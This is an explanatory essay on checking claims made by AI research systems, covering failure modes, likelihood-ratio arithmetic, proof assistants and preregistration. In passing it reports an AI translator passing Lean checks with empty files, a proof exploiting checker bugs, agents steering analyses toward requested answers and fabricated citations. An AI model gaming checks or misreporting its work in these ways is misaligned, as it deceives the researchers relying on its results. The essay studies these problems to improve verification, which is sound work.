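# Checking AI-Generated Scientific Claims: Registered Predictions, Source Removal and False-Input Controls

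## Why a new claim from an AI system is hard to check

A research system is an AI system that produces scientific hypotheses, analyses or reports. It is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue and answer text, with tools for searching the web, opening documents and running code. Companies sell the simpler versions as "deep research", where a user types a question and gets a report with citations some minutes later. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a progression in three phases. Systems in the first phase find facts, and those in the second combine many sources into a report. Those in the third, called "AI scientists", propose hypotheses and test them, and they are the only ones meant to produce claims that nobody has made before.

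*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this third sort. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses, adds summaries of the results to a shared record, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. In an average run it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. At the end it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a code notebook.

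An AI-generated report can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so each claim needs its own check. A claim is one statement in a system's output that could be true or false on its own.

### Where error enters

Shi and colleagues divide the work of a research system into planning, acquiring information, managing memory and writing the answer, and each stage can fail in a different way.

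In planning, the system breaks the user's question into smaller ones. It can lose one of the user's conditions at this step, and the rest of the run may then accurately answer a different question. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the visible working of six systems on 100 tasks, chosen because such systems do badly on them. Among the five systems that showed their planning, the share of the user's conditions that a system never acted on ranged from 4% for OpenAI's to 28% for Salesforce's. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which uses its own taxonomy, classes 10.55% of failures as "failure to understand requirements".

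When the system then searches, its queries may be too vague, a website may block automated readers, or the system may rely on a search engine's snippet without opening the page. It may also stop too early. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped before it had enough evidence on 20 of 100 tasks in one benchmark and 75 of 100 in another. Stopping early is particularly bad for a new claim, because the next paper in the search results may refute the claim or have already made it.

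A system can also retrieve relevant evidence and then leave it out of its report. Zhan and colleagues sorted retrieved passages into groups by meaning. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the systems ignored 74% of the large ones, where many passages repeat a point, and 84% of the small ones, although the two kinds were about equally relevant. A single paper that contradicts twenty others would form a small group. The systems also tended to rely on what they had retrieved early in the run.

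When a system also analyses data, its code may run correctly but its conclusion may go beyond what the data support. In one run, Kosmos studied chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that certain molecules had increased because the brain was recycling them rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset could not establish this. It held only the amounts of each chemical, and ruling out new production requires measuring flow over time.

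When an AI system writes a report, it may cite a paper that does not support the sentence, or fill a gap from model memory, which is what the model learned in training and can use without a supplied source. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, 10% to 15% of each system's claims had no support in anything it had retrieved, and a further 7% to 21% cited the wrong document. Yu and colleagues found unsupported content in 80 of 100 runs of one open research framework and in 25 of 100 runs of another. They used GPT-5 as the judge, and GPT-5 had also written the second framework's reports. Shi and colleagues list a preference for similar systems among the known biases of AI judges, so this bias may explain some of the difference.

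One error can also cause others. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, under 2% of planned steps relied on an earlier fabrication. But in Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that caused others occurred in the first third of the run, when they could affect the most later steps.

These rates come from hard tasks and older, weaker models, so they are a poor guide to how often a current system makes mistakes. The list of where errors occur is likely to stay useful for longer than the rates.

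The evidence from Kosmos bears most directly on new claims. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to confirm or refute each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements that came from data analysis and 82.1% of those that came from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The percentages imply that there were only 19 statements of this last type, 11 of them confirmed, so the figure is rough. The lower rate is still what one would expect, because a statement that joins two findings is supported only by the inference connecting them, not by a paper that already reports it. New claims very often join findings in this way.

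### Looking it up

In an invented example, a system reads three papers. Paper A reports that compound K lowers the level of enzyme E. Paper B reports that high levels of E worsen scarring in nerves. Paper C reviews an unrelated subject. The system then claims that K reduces nerve scarring. None of the papers states this, and a search of the wider literature doesn't find it either.

Anyone can check what the system took from A and B by opening A and B. For the claim about scarring there is nothing to open. Crossing "known or new" with "true or false" gives four cases:

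| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Known | "K lowers E", if paper A is right. A search finds it. | "K lowers E", if paper A is wrong. A search finds it, with a citation. |
| New | "K reduces nerve scarring", if it does. A search finds nothing. | "K reduces nerve scarring", if it does not. A search finds nothing. |

Claims in the upper row are less secure than they look, because a search confirms only that a claim has been published. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, give the example of a published claim that some organisms build themselves with arsenic. Later work overturned it, after years of effort on failed replications. Still, a reader can start checking a claim in the upper row by criticising its method or repeating its experiment.

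Both cells in the lower row contain the same sentence and the same search result. The sentence's absence from the literature doesn't show whether it is a discovery or a mistake, since most mistakes have never been published either. It might even be absent because someone tried K on damaged nerves, saw no effect and did not publish.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a hypothesis can't be checked for correctness when a system proposes it, because it concerns something not yet known. Developers instead have people, or another language model, rate the idea for novelty and plausibility. The paper therefore separates novelty as judged, where a panel finds an idea new and interesting, from novelty as valid, where the idea turns out to be both new and true. Developers reported a method of checking novelty for 9 of the 24 systems examined. This count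 is approximate, because a second reader, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on this item for only six systems in ten. Even a perfect novelty check would separate only the rows of the table, not the columns.

Scientists have always faced this problem with their own hypotheses, but Cornelio and colleagues argue that AI systems now generate hypotheses faster than anyone can verify them, and that much of the verification still depends on slow work by experts. Cory-Wright, who co-wrote that paper, makes the same case more plainly in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, observing that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the same rate as the ideas. Neither text measures the backlog, but the argument depends only on the difference in speed, which is hard to dispute when a single overnight run produces several reports.

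A claim can be true even when the evidence for it is worthless. Cornelio and colleagues also describe the astronomer Walter Sydney Adams, who claimed in 1924 to have confirmed the gravitational redshift, a stretching of light by gravity that Einstein's theory predicts. The redshift is real, but Adams's measurements and assumptions were flawed. A research system can likewise be right about K by luck, so a check may show whether the claim is true but not whether the system had good grounds for it, or the reverse.

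### A paragraph of proposals

In section 6.4.2 of their survey, Shi and colleagues discuss the boundary between novelty and hallucination (a model's fluent statement of something unfounded) and bring together a set of checks. They write that existing measures either score how far an idea is from published ones or use a language model to rate its originality, and that neither can distinguish creative recombination from unfounded speculation.

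They distinguish two kinds of novelty. Generative novelty is a new combination of ideas or a new perspective, which may be true or false. Deductive novelty is a new conclusion that follows logically from known facts. A deductive claim is easier to check, because a reader who accepts the facts only has to go through the steps.

The claim that compound K reduces scarring does not follow from the premises that K lowers E and that high E worsens scarring, though it looks like a deduction. K might lower E in the liver but not in nerves, lower it too little to matter, or do some other harm that cancels the benefit. The claim's novelty is generative, and reasoning alone cannot settle whether it is true. The same is probably true of most claims in the natural sciences. Mathematicians can check a deduction with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step, but Cornelio and colleagues note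 that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms for such a program to work from.

To tell sound novelty from unsound, Shi and colleagues suggest that researchers register testable claims in advance with plans for verifying them, tie each claim to clear sources, and remove sources systematically to learn which are necessary or sufficient. They also suggest inserting control examples or false information to see how often a system produces incorrect results that seem original. Finally, they suggest giving a system only documents from before a certain date, then checking whether later publications support its output.

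The survey suggests all of this in one paragraph, with no experiment to support it, and the works it cites had other purposes. For registration, source links and source removal, it cites miniF2F and PutnamBench, two sets of competition mathematics problems on which programs try to produce formal proofs. These problem sets contain no sources to remove. For false inputs, it cites FaithEval, which tests whether a model keeps to the text it is given even when that text is false. This is nearly the opposite of what a research system should do. The citations for date cut-offs fit better, because ForecastBench scores forecasts of future events and ExAnte tests whether a model can reason as of an earlier date. The paragraph is a useful list of things to try, but evidence on whether any of them works has to come from other studies.

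Applied to the claim that K reduces nerve scarring, the checks would run as follows.

- For a registered prediction with a verification plan, researchers write down and date, before any experiment, how much K should reduce scarring, in which animals, and what result would count as failure.
- For a date cut-off test, they give the system only papers from before a chosen year and see whether studies from later years found that K reduces scarring.
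- For claim–source links, a reader opens papers A and B at the cited passages, confirms that they report what the system took from them, and marks the step that joins them as the system's own.
- For source removal, the system runs again without paper B, and then without paper C, to show whether the claim disappears in the first case and stays in the second.
- For a seeded false document, researchers slip in a paper they know to be false, which reports that a compound M also lowers E, and count the runs in which the system concludes that M reduces nerve scarring too.
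- For a negative control, they shuffle the labels in a dataset of treated and untreated nerves, so that K can have no effect in it, and see whether the system reports one anyway.
- For the false-originality rate, judges rate many claims like this one for originality, and researchers work out what share of the incorrect ones the judges called original.

The registered prediction and the date cut-off test give evidence about whether K works. Links and source removal concern the claim's grounds, because they show where it came from. The seeded document, the shuffled data and the originality ratings measure how readily the system, or its judges, would accept a claim of this sort if it were false, so they don't test K itself. But that rate determines how strongly a convincing report supports K. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) includes it in the likelihood ratio, which is how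 much more often a convincing result appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

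## How much a convincing result is worth

A convincing report makes its claim more credible only if false claims seldom get reports that look equally good. Kamitani and Shirakawa put this into numbers. They write T for "the claim is true" and C for "the output looks convincing" to whoever judges it. A reader can observe C but wants to know T, and the likelihood ratio connects the two:

likelihood ratio = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

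The top term is the chance that the output looks convincing if the claim is true, which statisticians call power. The bottom term, the denominator, is the chance that it looks convincing if the claim is false. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

odds after seeing C = odds before seeing C × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance of being true means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the convincing output provides no evidence.

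In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, a true claim looks convincing with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability g = 1/50, which makes a true claim 45 times as likely to look convincing. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and 10% of them are true. Of the 100 true claims, 90 look convincing, and so do 18 of the 900 false ones. Therefore, 90 of the 108 convincing claims, about 83%, are true.

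The denominator, g, matters most because power cannot rise above 1. Perfect power would raise the ratio only from 45 to 50, whereas halving g would double it. If false claims looked convincing 45% of the time, the ratio would fall to 2. Kamitani and Shirakawa see this as the particular danger of generative AI, since developers train language models to write text that people find plausible, and plausible writing makes false claims more convincing too.

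Their value of 1/50 may be generous. In an experiment they cite, reviewers mistook 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. Judging whether an abstract is genuine differs from judging whether a claim is true, but if false claims passed that often, a convincing report could multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most about three.

Readers also tend to overestimate the ratio. Someone who reads a detailed hypothesis that fits the data may imagine a million other things the system could have written, and so assume the chance of a lucky fit was one in a million. With a power of 0.9, that assumption gives a ratio of 900,000, when the real ratio is 45. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap "phantom evidence". Adding detail to the report widens the gap, because the reader imagines more alternatives while the system's real chance of a lucky fit stays the same.

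### Many analyses and leaked answers

So far the system has made one attempt. Suppose instead that the claim is false and the system tries m independent analyses, then reports the best. Each analysis has a chance of 1 − g of looking unconvincing, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − g)^m. The chance that at least one looks convincing is therefore

1 − (1 − g)^m

With g = 1/50 and m = 20, the chance that a false claim produces at least one convincing result is about 0.33, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 2.7. Among the 1,000 claims, 90 true ones and about 299 false ones now look convincing, so a convincing claim has only a 23% chance of being true. The reader can't tell this from the report, which looks the same whether it came from one analysis or twenty. By the 35th analysis, a false claim is more likely than not to have produced a convincing result.

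The same thing happens with statistical tests. If there is no effect and someone runs 1,000 independent tests, the best result will typically lie about 3.1 standard deviations from the average, which a single test would reach by chance only about once in a thousand times. For a million tests, the figure is about 4.8. The figure grows slowly, but Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that AI makes it easy to go from a hundred attempts to a million.

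Their arithmetic is slightly off because they keep the power at 0.9 when the system reports the best of twenty analyses, even though a true claim also gets twenty attempts. If those attempts are independent, at least one is almost certain to look convincing, which makes the ratio 3.0 and the chance of truth 25%. The correction is minor here but large when power is low. With a power of 0.2, the ratio is 0.6 if power is held fixed, which would mean that a convincing result counts against the claim, and about 3.0 if power rises with the number of attempts. The correct ratio is probably between the two, because analyses of the same dataset tend to fail together.

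Leakage, where the answer reaches the system or the evaluation before the test, raises the denominator in another way. Kamitani and Shirakawa compare it to fishing in a pond that someone has stocked with the answers, where a big catch is no sign of skill. They write λ for the degree of leakage, which one can think of as the share of analyses that the answer has reached, and r for the chance that such an analysis looks convincing even though the claim is false. In place of g, the formula then takes

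(1 − λ)g + λr

Their illustration omits leakage. The table includes it, using invented values of λ = 0.1 and r = 0.9, and keeps the power at 0.9 throughout.

| | Chance that a false claim looks convincing | Likelihood ratio | Chance of truth if 10% of claims are true | Chance of truth if 1% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | 0.02 | 45 | 83% | 31% |
| One analysis, with leakage | 0.11 | 8.3 | 48% | 8% |
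| Best of 20 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 23% | 3% |
| Best of 20, with leakage | 0.90 | 1.0 | 10% | 1% |

In the bottom row the reader has learned nothing, even though only a tenth of the analyses leaked.

More successes from the same system add less evidence than the same number of independent successes, because results that share a model, a dataset or a shortcut tend to be right or wrong together. Kamitani and Shirakawa work through a simple statistical model in which n results with a correlation of ρ between each pair carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand results are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

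### Ioannidis on published findings

Most of this arithmetic is older than generative AI. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, asked how likely a published finding is to be true if the only thing known about it is that it passed a test of statistical significance. He wrote R for the odds that a relationship studied in a field is real, 1 − β for power, and α for the chance that a test finds a relationship where there is none, which by convention is 0.05. The share of findings that are true is then

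(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

This is Bayes's theorem again, with "statistically significant" in place of "convincing" and α in place of g. The odds that a finding is true are R multiplied by (1 − β)/α.

"Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" (Ioannidis, 2005) uses as its main example a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that raise the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, a study has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.05 = 12. A significant result raises the chance that a given variant matters from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000, so nearly all such results are false positives.

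Ioannidis then makes the example more realistic in two separate ways. First, he supposes that bias turns 10% of the analyses that should have been negative into positive findings, which cuts the figure to 4.4 in 10,000. His expression for how often a false relationship then produces a finding is the leakage formula with r set to 1. Second, he removes the bias and supposes that ten teams study the same question and one of them reports a positive result. His formula for this case is the one for the best of m analyses, except that he correctly lets the power rise with the number of teams. It gives about 2.5 in 10,000 (the essay prints 1.5).

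The claim in his title depends on assumptions about R and bias, which he accepts can only be approximate and partly subjective. They also vary widely between kinds of research. He estimates that findings from a well-run randomised trial are true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand, while findings from searches like the one for schizophrenia genes are almost never true. A research system that proposes hundreds of hypotheses seems closer to the gene search, which is a reason to take the 1% column of the table seriously.

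Kamitani and Shirakawa describe their argument as a generative-AI version of his. I think the important practical difference is that researchers choose α before a test, so they have at least a nominal figure for how often a false claim will pass. They have to measure how often a false claim will produce a convincing report, because nobody sets that rate in advance.

### What each check changes

Registering a prediction and its analysis in advance deals with selection by bringing the number of attempts, m, down towards 1. Correcting for multiple comparisons also deals with selection, by requiring a stronger result when there were more attempts, but it works only if someone knows how many there were. Neither method prevents leakage, because a system can register a perfect prediction if the answer was already in its training data.

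Date cut-offs and fresh data lower λ towards 0, but they don't limit the number of attempts. A researcher who tries one system after another on the same hidden results therefore reintroduces selection.

In a negative control, the researcher measures the denominator directly by counting how often the system reports an effect that is known to be absent. Kamitani and Shirakawa insist that the control must go through the whole procedure. If the system normally tries twenty analyses and reports the best, it must do the same in the control. A control that tests a single analysis would put the denominator at 0.02 when it is really 0.33, and the researcher would calculate a ratio of 45 instead of 2.7. They make the same point in reply to the objection that competent researchers already measure chance by shuffling their data and rerunning the analysis. They agree that this is the right practice, but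 say that such tests often leave out the selection and the leakage.

A negative control measures how often false claims pass a test, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Researchers would otherwise have to guess this rate, and it may be higher than they hoped. Measuring it doesn't strengthen the evidence, which would require a test that fewer false claims pass.

Kamitani and Shirakawa show this with an example from their own field, where programs try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from recordings of brain activity. Modern programs use an image generator that can produce a realistic picture even if the brain data supplied little more than "some kind of animal". Suppose the test is whether the picture looks realistic, and that genuine reconstructions pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%. The ratio is then 1.06, and a claim that had a 10% chance of being true before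 the test still has about a 10% chance after passing it. Now suppose the test is whether the same picture can be used to pick out what the person saw from 100 candidate images. Genuine reconstructions might pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, for a ratio of 90, and passing would raise the 10% chance to 91%.

All four of those probabilities are assumptions, though some data for the example come from a reanalysis of a published study. When images rebuilt from one set of computed features were scored using those same features, they could be matched to the correct original out of two about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers compared pixels instead, performance was close to chance. An identification test can therefore also mislead if it scores images using the same features the method used to rebuild them. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they took part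 in this reanalysis, that it had not yet passed peer review, and that they picked the case from several candidates. A case picked as the best example can show how the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

In the earlier invented example of compound K, the harder test might be to ask the system which of 100 compounds reduces nerve scarring, when an unpublished experiment has already found the one that does.

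### Polished reports and AI judges

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that a system adds no evidence when it rewrites its report to read better. They use the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Information about the world enters through the original data, which the system turns into a report for a judge to read. As long as each step uses only what the previous step produced, it can preserve or lose information about whether the claim is true, but it can't add any.

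Clear writing helps a reader see what is in the data, but a rewrite that makes every claim sound better can leave the reader worse off. If it raised the chance of looking convincing from 0.9 to 0.99 for true claims and from 0.02 to 0.5 for false ones, the ratio of the two chances would fall from 45 to about 2.

The theorem also applies to a language model that grades the report by reading it. The grader could add evidence by using outside information, such as a reference answer or new data. With only the text, it can at best judge the text well, and it may fail to do that if it is similar to the model that wrote the report, because similar models make similar mistakes.

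Several studies have measured how similar those mistakes are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. They then used one model's answers to mark the others. The scores were too high for models weaker than the one used for marking, particularly those from the same company, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

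More recent judges seem no more independent of one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict, without an explanation. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% that independent errors would produce. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The judges were rating essays, chatbot replies and students' answers, so extending the result to scientific claims is a guess.

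If it does hold, a second opinion from an AI judge is worth very little. Suppose the second judge approves 90% of the false claims that the first wrongly approved. Its approval can then multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. With the illustrative figures above, a fully independent judge's approval would multiply them by 45.

AI reviewers may also favour AI writing. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed research papers and gave higher scores to those written by language models than to comparable papers by people. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written one in 10 (33.3%). I would not put much weight on this result alone, because the sample is small and the AI reviewers were more likely to have erred on the pairs with the largest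 gaps.

### Proofs and counterexamples

In mathematics the denominator, the chance that a false claim produces a convincing result, can be almost zero. A proof assistant verifies every step, so it has no valid proof of a false statement to accept. Kamitani and Shirakawa call such a checker an oracle, meaning an independent verifier that a fake cannot easily pass. If g = 0, the chance that a false claim passes at least once in m attempts, 1 − (1 − g)^m, is also 0 for any m. A proof is therefore just as good if the AI system failed a million times before finding it.

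An example from July 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. It is about maps that take a point with n complex coordinates to another such point by means of polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone by another polynomial map. With the AI model Claude Fable, researchers found a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Writing u for 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

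- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check by hand that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The point (0, 0, −1/4) has u = 1 and goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). The point (1, −3/2, 13/2) has u = −1/2, so its first coordinate becomes −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two become 0. A short calculation also shows that the determinant is constant and equal to −2.

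The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification" and contrasts it with how hard the map would be to find. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so 1,299 coefficients have to cancel, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to succeed. A reader's confidence in the result doesn't depend on how hard the map was to find or how Fable found it.

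Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle. They confirmed the determinant and the coinciding points, proved that the map has no polynomial inverse, and extended the counterexample to every dimension above three. They say their result does not cover two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

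Even when a formal check succeeds, the statement that the computer checked may not be the one people care about. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 university-level theorems into the language of Lean, another proof assistant. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that Lean accepted as well formed 87.2% of the time, but only 57.7% of all its translations also passed a test of whether they meant the same as the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real errors, such as a changed condition, so a correct proof of one of those statements might not prove the original theorem.

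A system can even pass by stating nothing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automated translator whose first five outputs were empty files, which Lean compiled without errors. After its developers blocked empty outputs, the translator failed in other ways, including by stating only one direction of an "A if and only if B" theorem.

Newer models translate much better. In the same study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their statements accepted on the first attempt, and a review traced only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. The warning about similar judges applies here, because one reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5 and the other was, like GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, though the researchers had tested this review against human labels. The risk of a translation error is small for the Jacobian counterexample in any case, because the statement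 is short enough for a mathematician to read.

The checker itself can also be faulty. The release notes of Lean (2026), version 4.32.2, describe a bug that allowed a specially built program to get any statement accepted, including a contradiction. Lean had already accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving or tripling whole numbers, only because of this bug, according to the developers' account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Someone reduced the "disproof" to a minimal example three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of that report. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, so it makes sense to run a proof through more than one checker. However, Ramana Kumar, who had published the "disproof", showed that a proof could exploit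 different bugs in both checkers at once.

A check also doesn't explain why a claim is true. Tao wrote the post largely to make the counterexample seem less miraculous, and he admits he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. No proof assistant can check the claim about compound K, so the closest equivalent would be an experiment with criteria fixed in advance.

### Objections to the framework

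The mathematics here is Bayes's theorem, and Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that it isn't new. They say their contribution is to identify which term generative AI makes worse and to connect that term to a procedure for measuring it. I think that is a fair description, and that the connection to measurement is the more valuable part because Ioannidis already had similar versions of both formulas.

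The prior arguably matters more than the likelihood ratio. The table gives this some support, since even a ratio of 45 raises a claim with a 1% prior to only a 31% probability. Kamitani and Shirakawa answer that the prior is more subjective and varies by field, while the ratio is easier to apply across fields. They add that large numbers of false AI-generated claims would also lower the prior, which makes their warning stronger.

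A harder problem is deciding what counts as "not T". The claim that K reduces nerve scarring could be false because K does nothing, because it works only in the liver, or because paper B was wrong. A system might rarely make a convincing case for a compound that does nothing but often make one for a near miss. Suppose that half of all false claims are crude and look convincing 1% of the time, while the other half are near misses and look convincing 40% of the time. The overall denominator is then about 0.2 and the ratio about 4.4, but a researcher who tested only crude falsehoods would report a ratio of 90. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that the denominator depends on this choice. They say researchers should specify the ways the claim could be false, measure against those, and always report which version of "not T" a figure refers to. This makes clear what the figure measures, but researchers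 may still overlook the falsehood that matters.

Low power also weakens the evidence from a convincing result. The argument that the denominator decides everything holds only if true claims nearly always look convincing, and Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that studies in psychology and neuroscience often miss real effects. A stricter test can make this worse. If it halves g to 0.01 but also cuts the power from 0.9 to 0.3, the ratio falls from 45 to 30, so a convincing result is weaker evidence than before. An unconvincing result also becomes less informative, dividing the odds by only 1.4 instead of about ten. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore advise choosing the test with the highest ratio, which need not be the one with the lowest denominator.

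Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that better models will make fewer convincing mistakes only if training rewards being true as well as looking true. A model trained against the same judge that later decides whether its output is convincing learns to satisfy that judge, so developers have to keep the judge out of training. Their argument seems right about the ratio but leaves out the prior, which is the share of a system's claims that are true. If that share were half rather than a tenth, a convincing report would be right 73% of the time even with a ratio of only 2.7.

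Finally, m is hard to know. Researchers can seldom say how many analyses they might have tried, and variations on one analysis don't count as independent attempts. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that there is no unique way to count attempts, so they ask for a record of every analysis run and the rule for choosing which to report. Any value of m derived from that record is a lower bound. They also recognize that a reviewer may judge an author who reports forty attempts more harshly than a rival who doesn't mention theirs.

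## Predictions fixed before the test

If one analysis has a 2% chance of making a false claim look convincing, a research system that reports the best of twenty independent analyses has about a 33% chance of doing so. Registration addresses this by allowing only the analysis named in advance. Before anyone knows the result, researchers write and date a registered prediction, which states what they expect to observe, and a verification plan, which fixes how they will decide whether they observed it. They then run the test and report the outcome, whatever it is.

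Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes how preregistration spread. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials that opened in 2000, now holds over half a million entries. Psychologists followed after a large project in 2015 repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Registered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results than unregistered ones. This is consistent with registration preventing false positives, though researchers who register may also choose different questions.

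### A plan for compound K

The claim "K reduces nerve scarring" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify an animal, dose, date or amount, so almost any improvement in any nerve could count as a success. The first step is to choose a measurable outcome, such as the area of scar tissue in a rat's sciatic nerve 28 days after a crush injury.

In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a format that helps fix predictions before a test. They ask language models to write each research proposal in six fields: the gap in the literature, the hypothesis, the smallest test that could settle it, one decisive measurement, the result that would support the hypothesis and the result that would refute it. They describe two proposals with nearly the same hypothesis, one relying on an overall score that many different mechanisms could improve and the other measuring the proposed mechanism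 itself. An AI judge and most of the human judges preferred the second. Suppose a proposal claims that a treatment, K, reduces nerve scarring in rats. "Overall nerve recovery" would be a poor measurement because a painkiller that helped the rats walk might improve it without affecting the scars. If the proposal also claims that K works by lowering enzyme E, the plan should include measuring E in the nerve.

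The plan then needs a direction, a size and a probability. Suppose the system predicts 30% less scar tissue, and the researchers decide that a reduction under 20% would be too small to matter. The system also gives the test a 40% chance of success, so the researchers can check later whether its confidence was justified.

| What the plan fixes | Entry for compound K |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Scar area 28 days after injury, measured by someone who doesn't know which rats received K |
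| Direction and size | A reduction of at least 20%; the system expects 30% |
| Probability of success | 40% |
| Data | 30 treated and 30 untreated rats, assigned at random, with a fixed dose and rules for exclusions |
| Analysis | Difference between the two group averages, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Success | The measured reduction is 20% or more |
| Refutation | The whole confidence interval lies below a 20% reduction |
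| Any other result | Inconclusive, and reported as inconclusive |
| System | Model version, prompts, sources, settings, number of runs, and the rule that picked K from the outputs |
| Record | A public, dated copy, deposited before the first rat receives K |

The researchers can work out in advance how strong the evidence would be. This calculation assumes that the standard deviation of scar area between rats is a quarter of the average. If K does nothing, chance would produce a "success" roughly once in 1,000 experiments. If K reduces scarring by 30%, the experiment would succeed about 94% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a 30% reduction over no effect is more than 900. If K reduces scarring by only 10%, the experiment would still succeed about 6% of the time, so the ratio for a 30% reduction over a 10% reduction is about 15.

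The refuting result needs as much thought as the successful one, because a plan can name a refuting result that is unlikely to occur even if the prediction is false. With 30 rats in each group, a useless compound would meet the condition for refutation about 86% of the time. With five in each group, it would do so only about 20% of the time, because the confidence interval would be much wider.

### Two agents and one dataset

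The plan has to fix the analysis as well as the outcome. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to use defensible methods but could choose which people to include, how to weight them, what to adjust for and how to construct the measure of depression.

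Each agent found what its instructions asked for. The first reported that vitamin D levels 10 nanomoles per litre higher were associated with depression scores 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

The two results are closer than they look from the p-values alone. The second agent gave its estimate per nanomole. On the first agent's scale, its confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. Both agents also found that any effect is tiny on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Fa and Culjak's experiment shows why a plan should state the size of the effect it predicts. If a plan had predicted a difference of one point between people whose levels differ by 50 nanomoles, both analyses would have refuted it. The experiment also shows that an agent can steer an analysis towards a requested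 answer, but with one analysis on each side, it can't show how often this works.

Fa and Culjak draw a broader contrast between analysing scientific data and writing software. A coding agent can run its code, and each failed test rules out a wrong program, so more attempts bring it closer to a correct one. An agent that keeps reanalysing the same scientific data mostly finds more explanations that fit. Only new experiments, designed so that rival explanations predict different results, can rule out many of them.

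Fa and Culjak want authors to submit every agent-assisted claim that lacks an experiment together with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent can attack a claim as easily as it can make one. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that designs a sequence of tests to refute a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. So far it has worked only with existing databases. They would treat an agent's conclusion as a hypothesis until someone tests it in an experiment.

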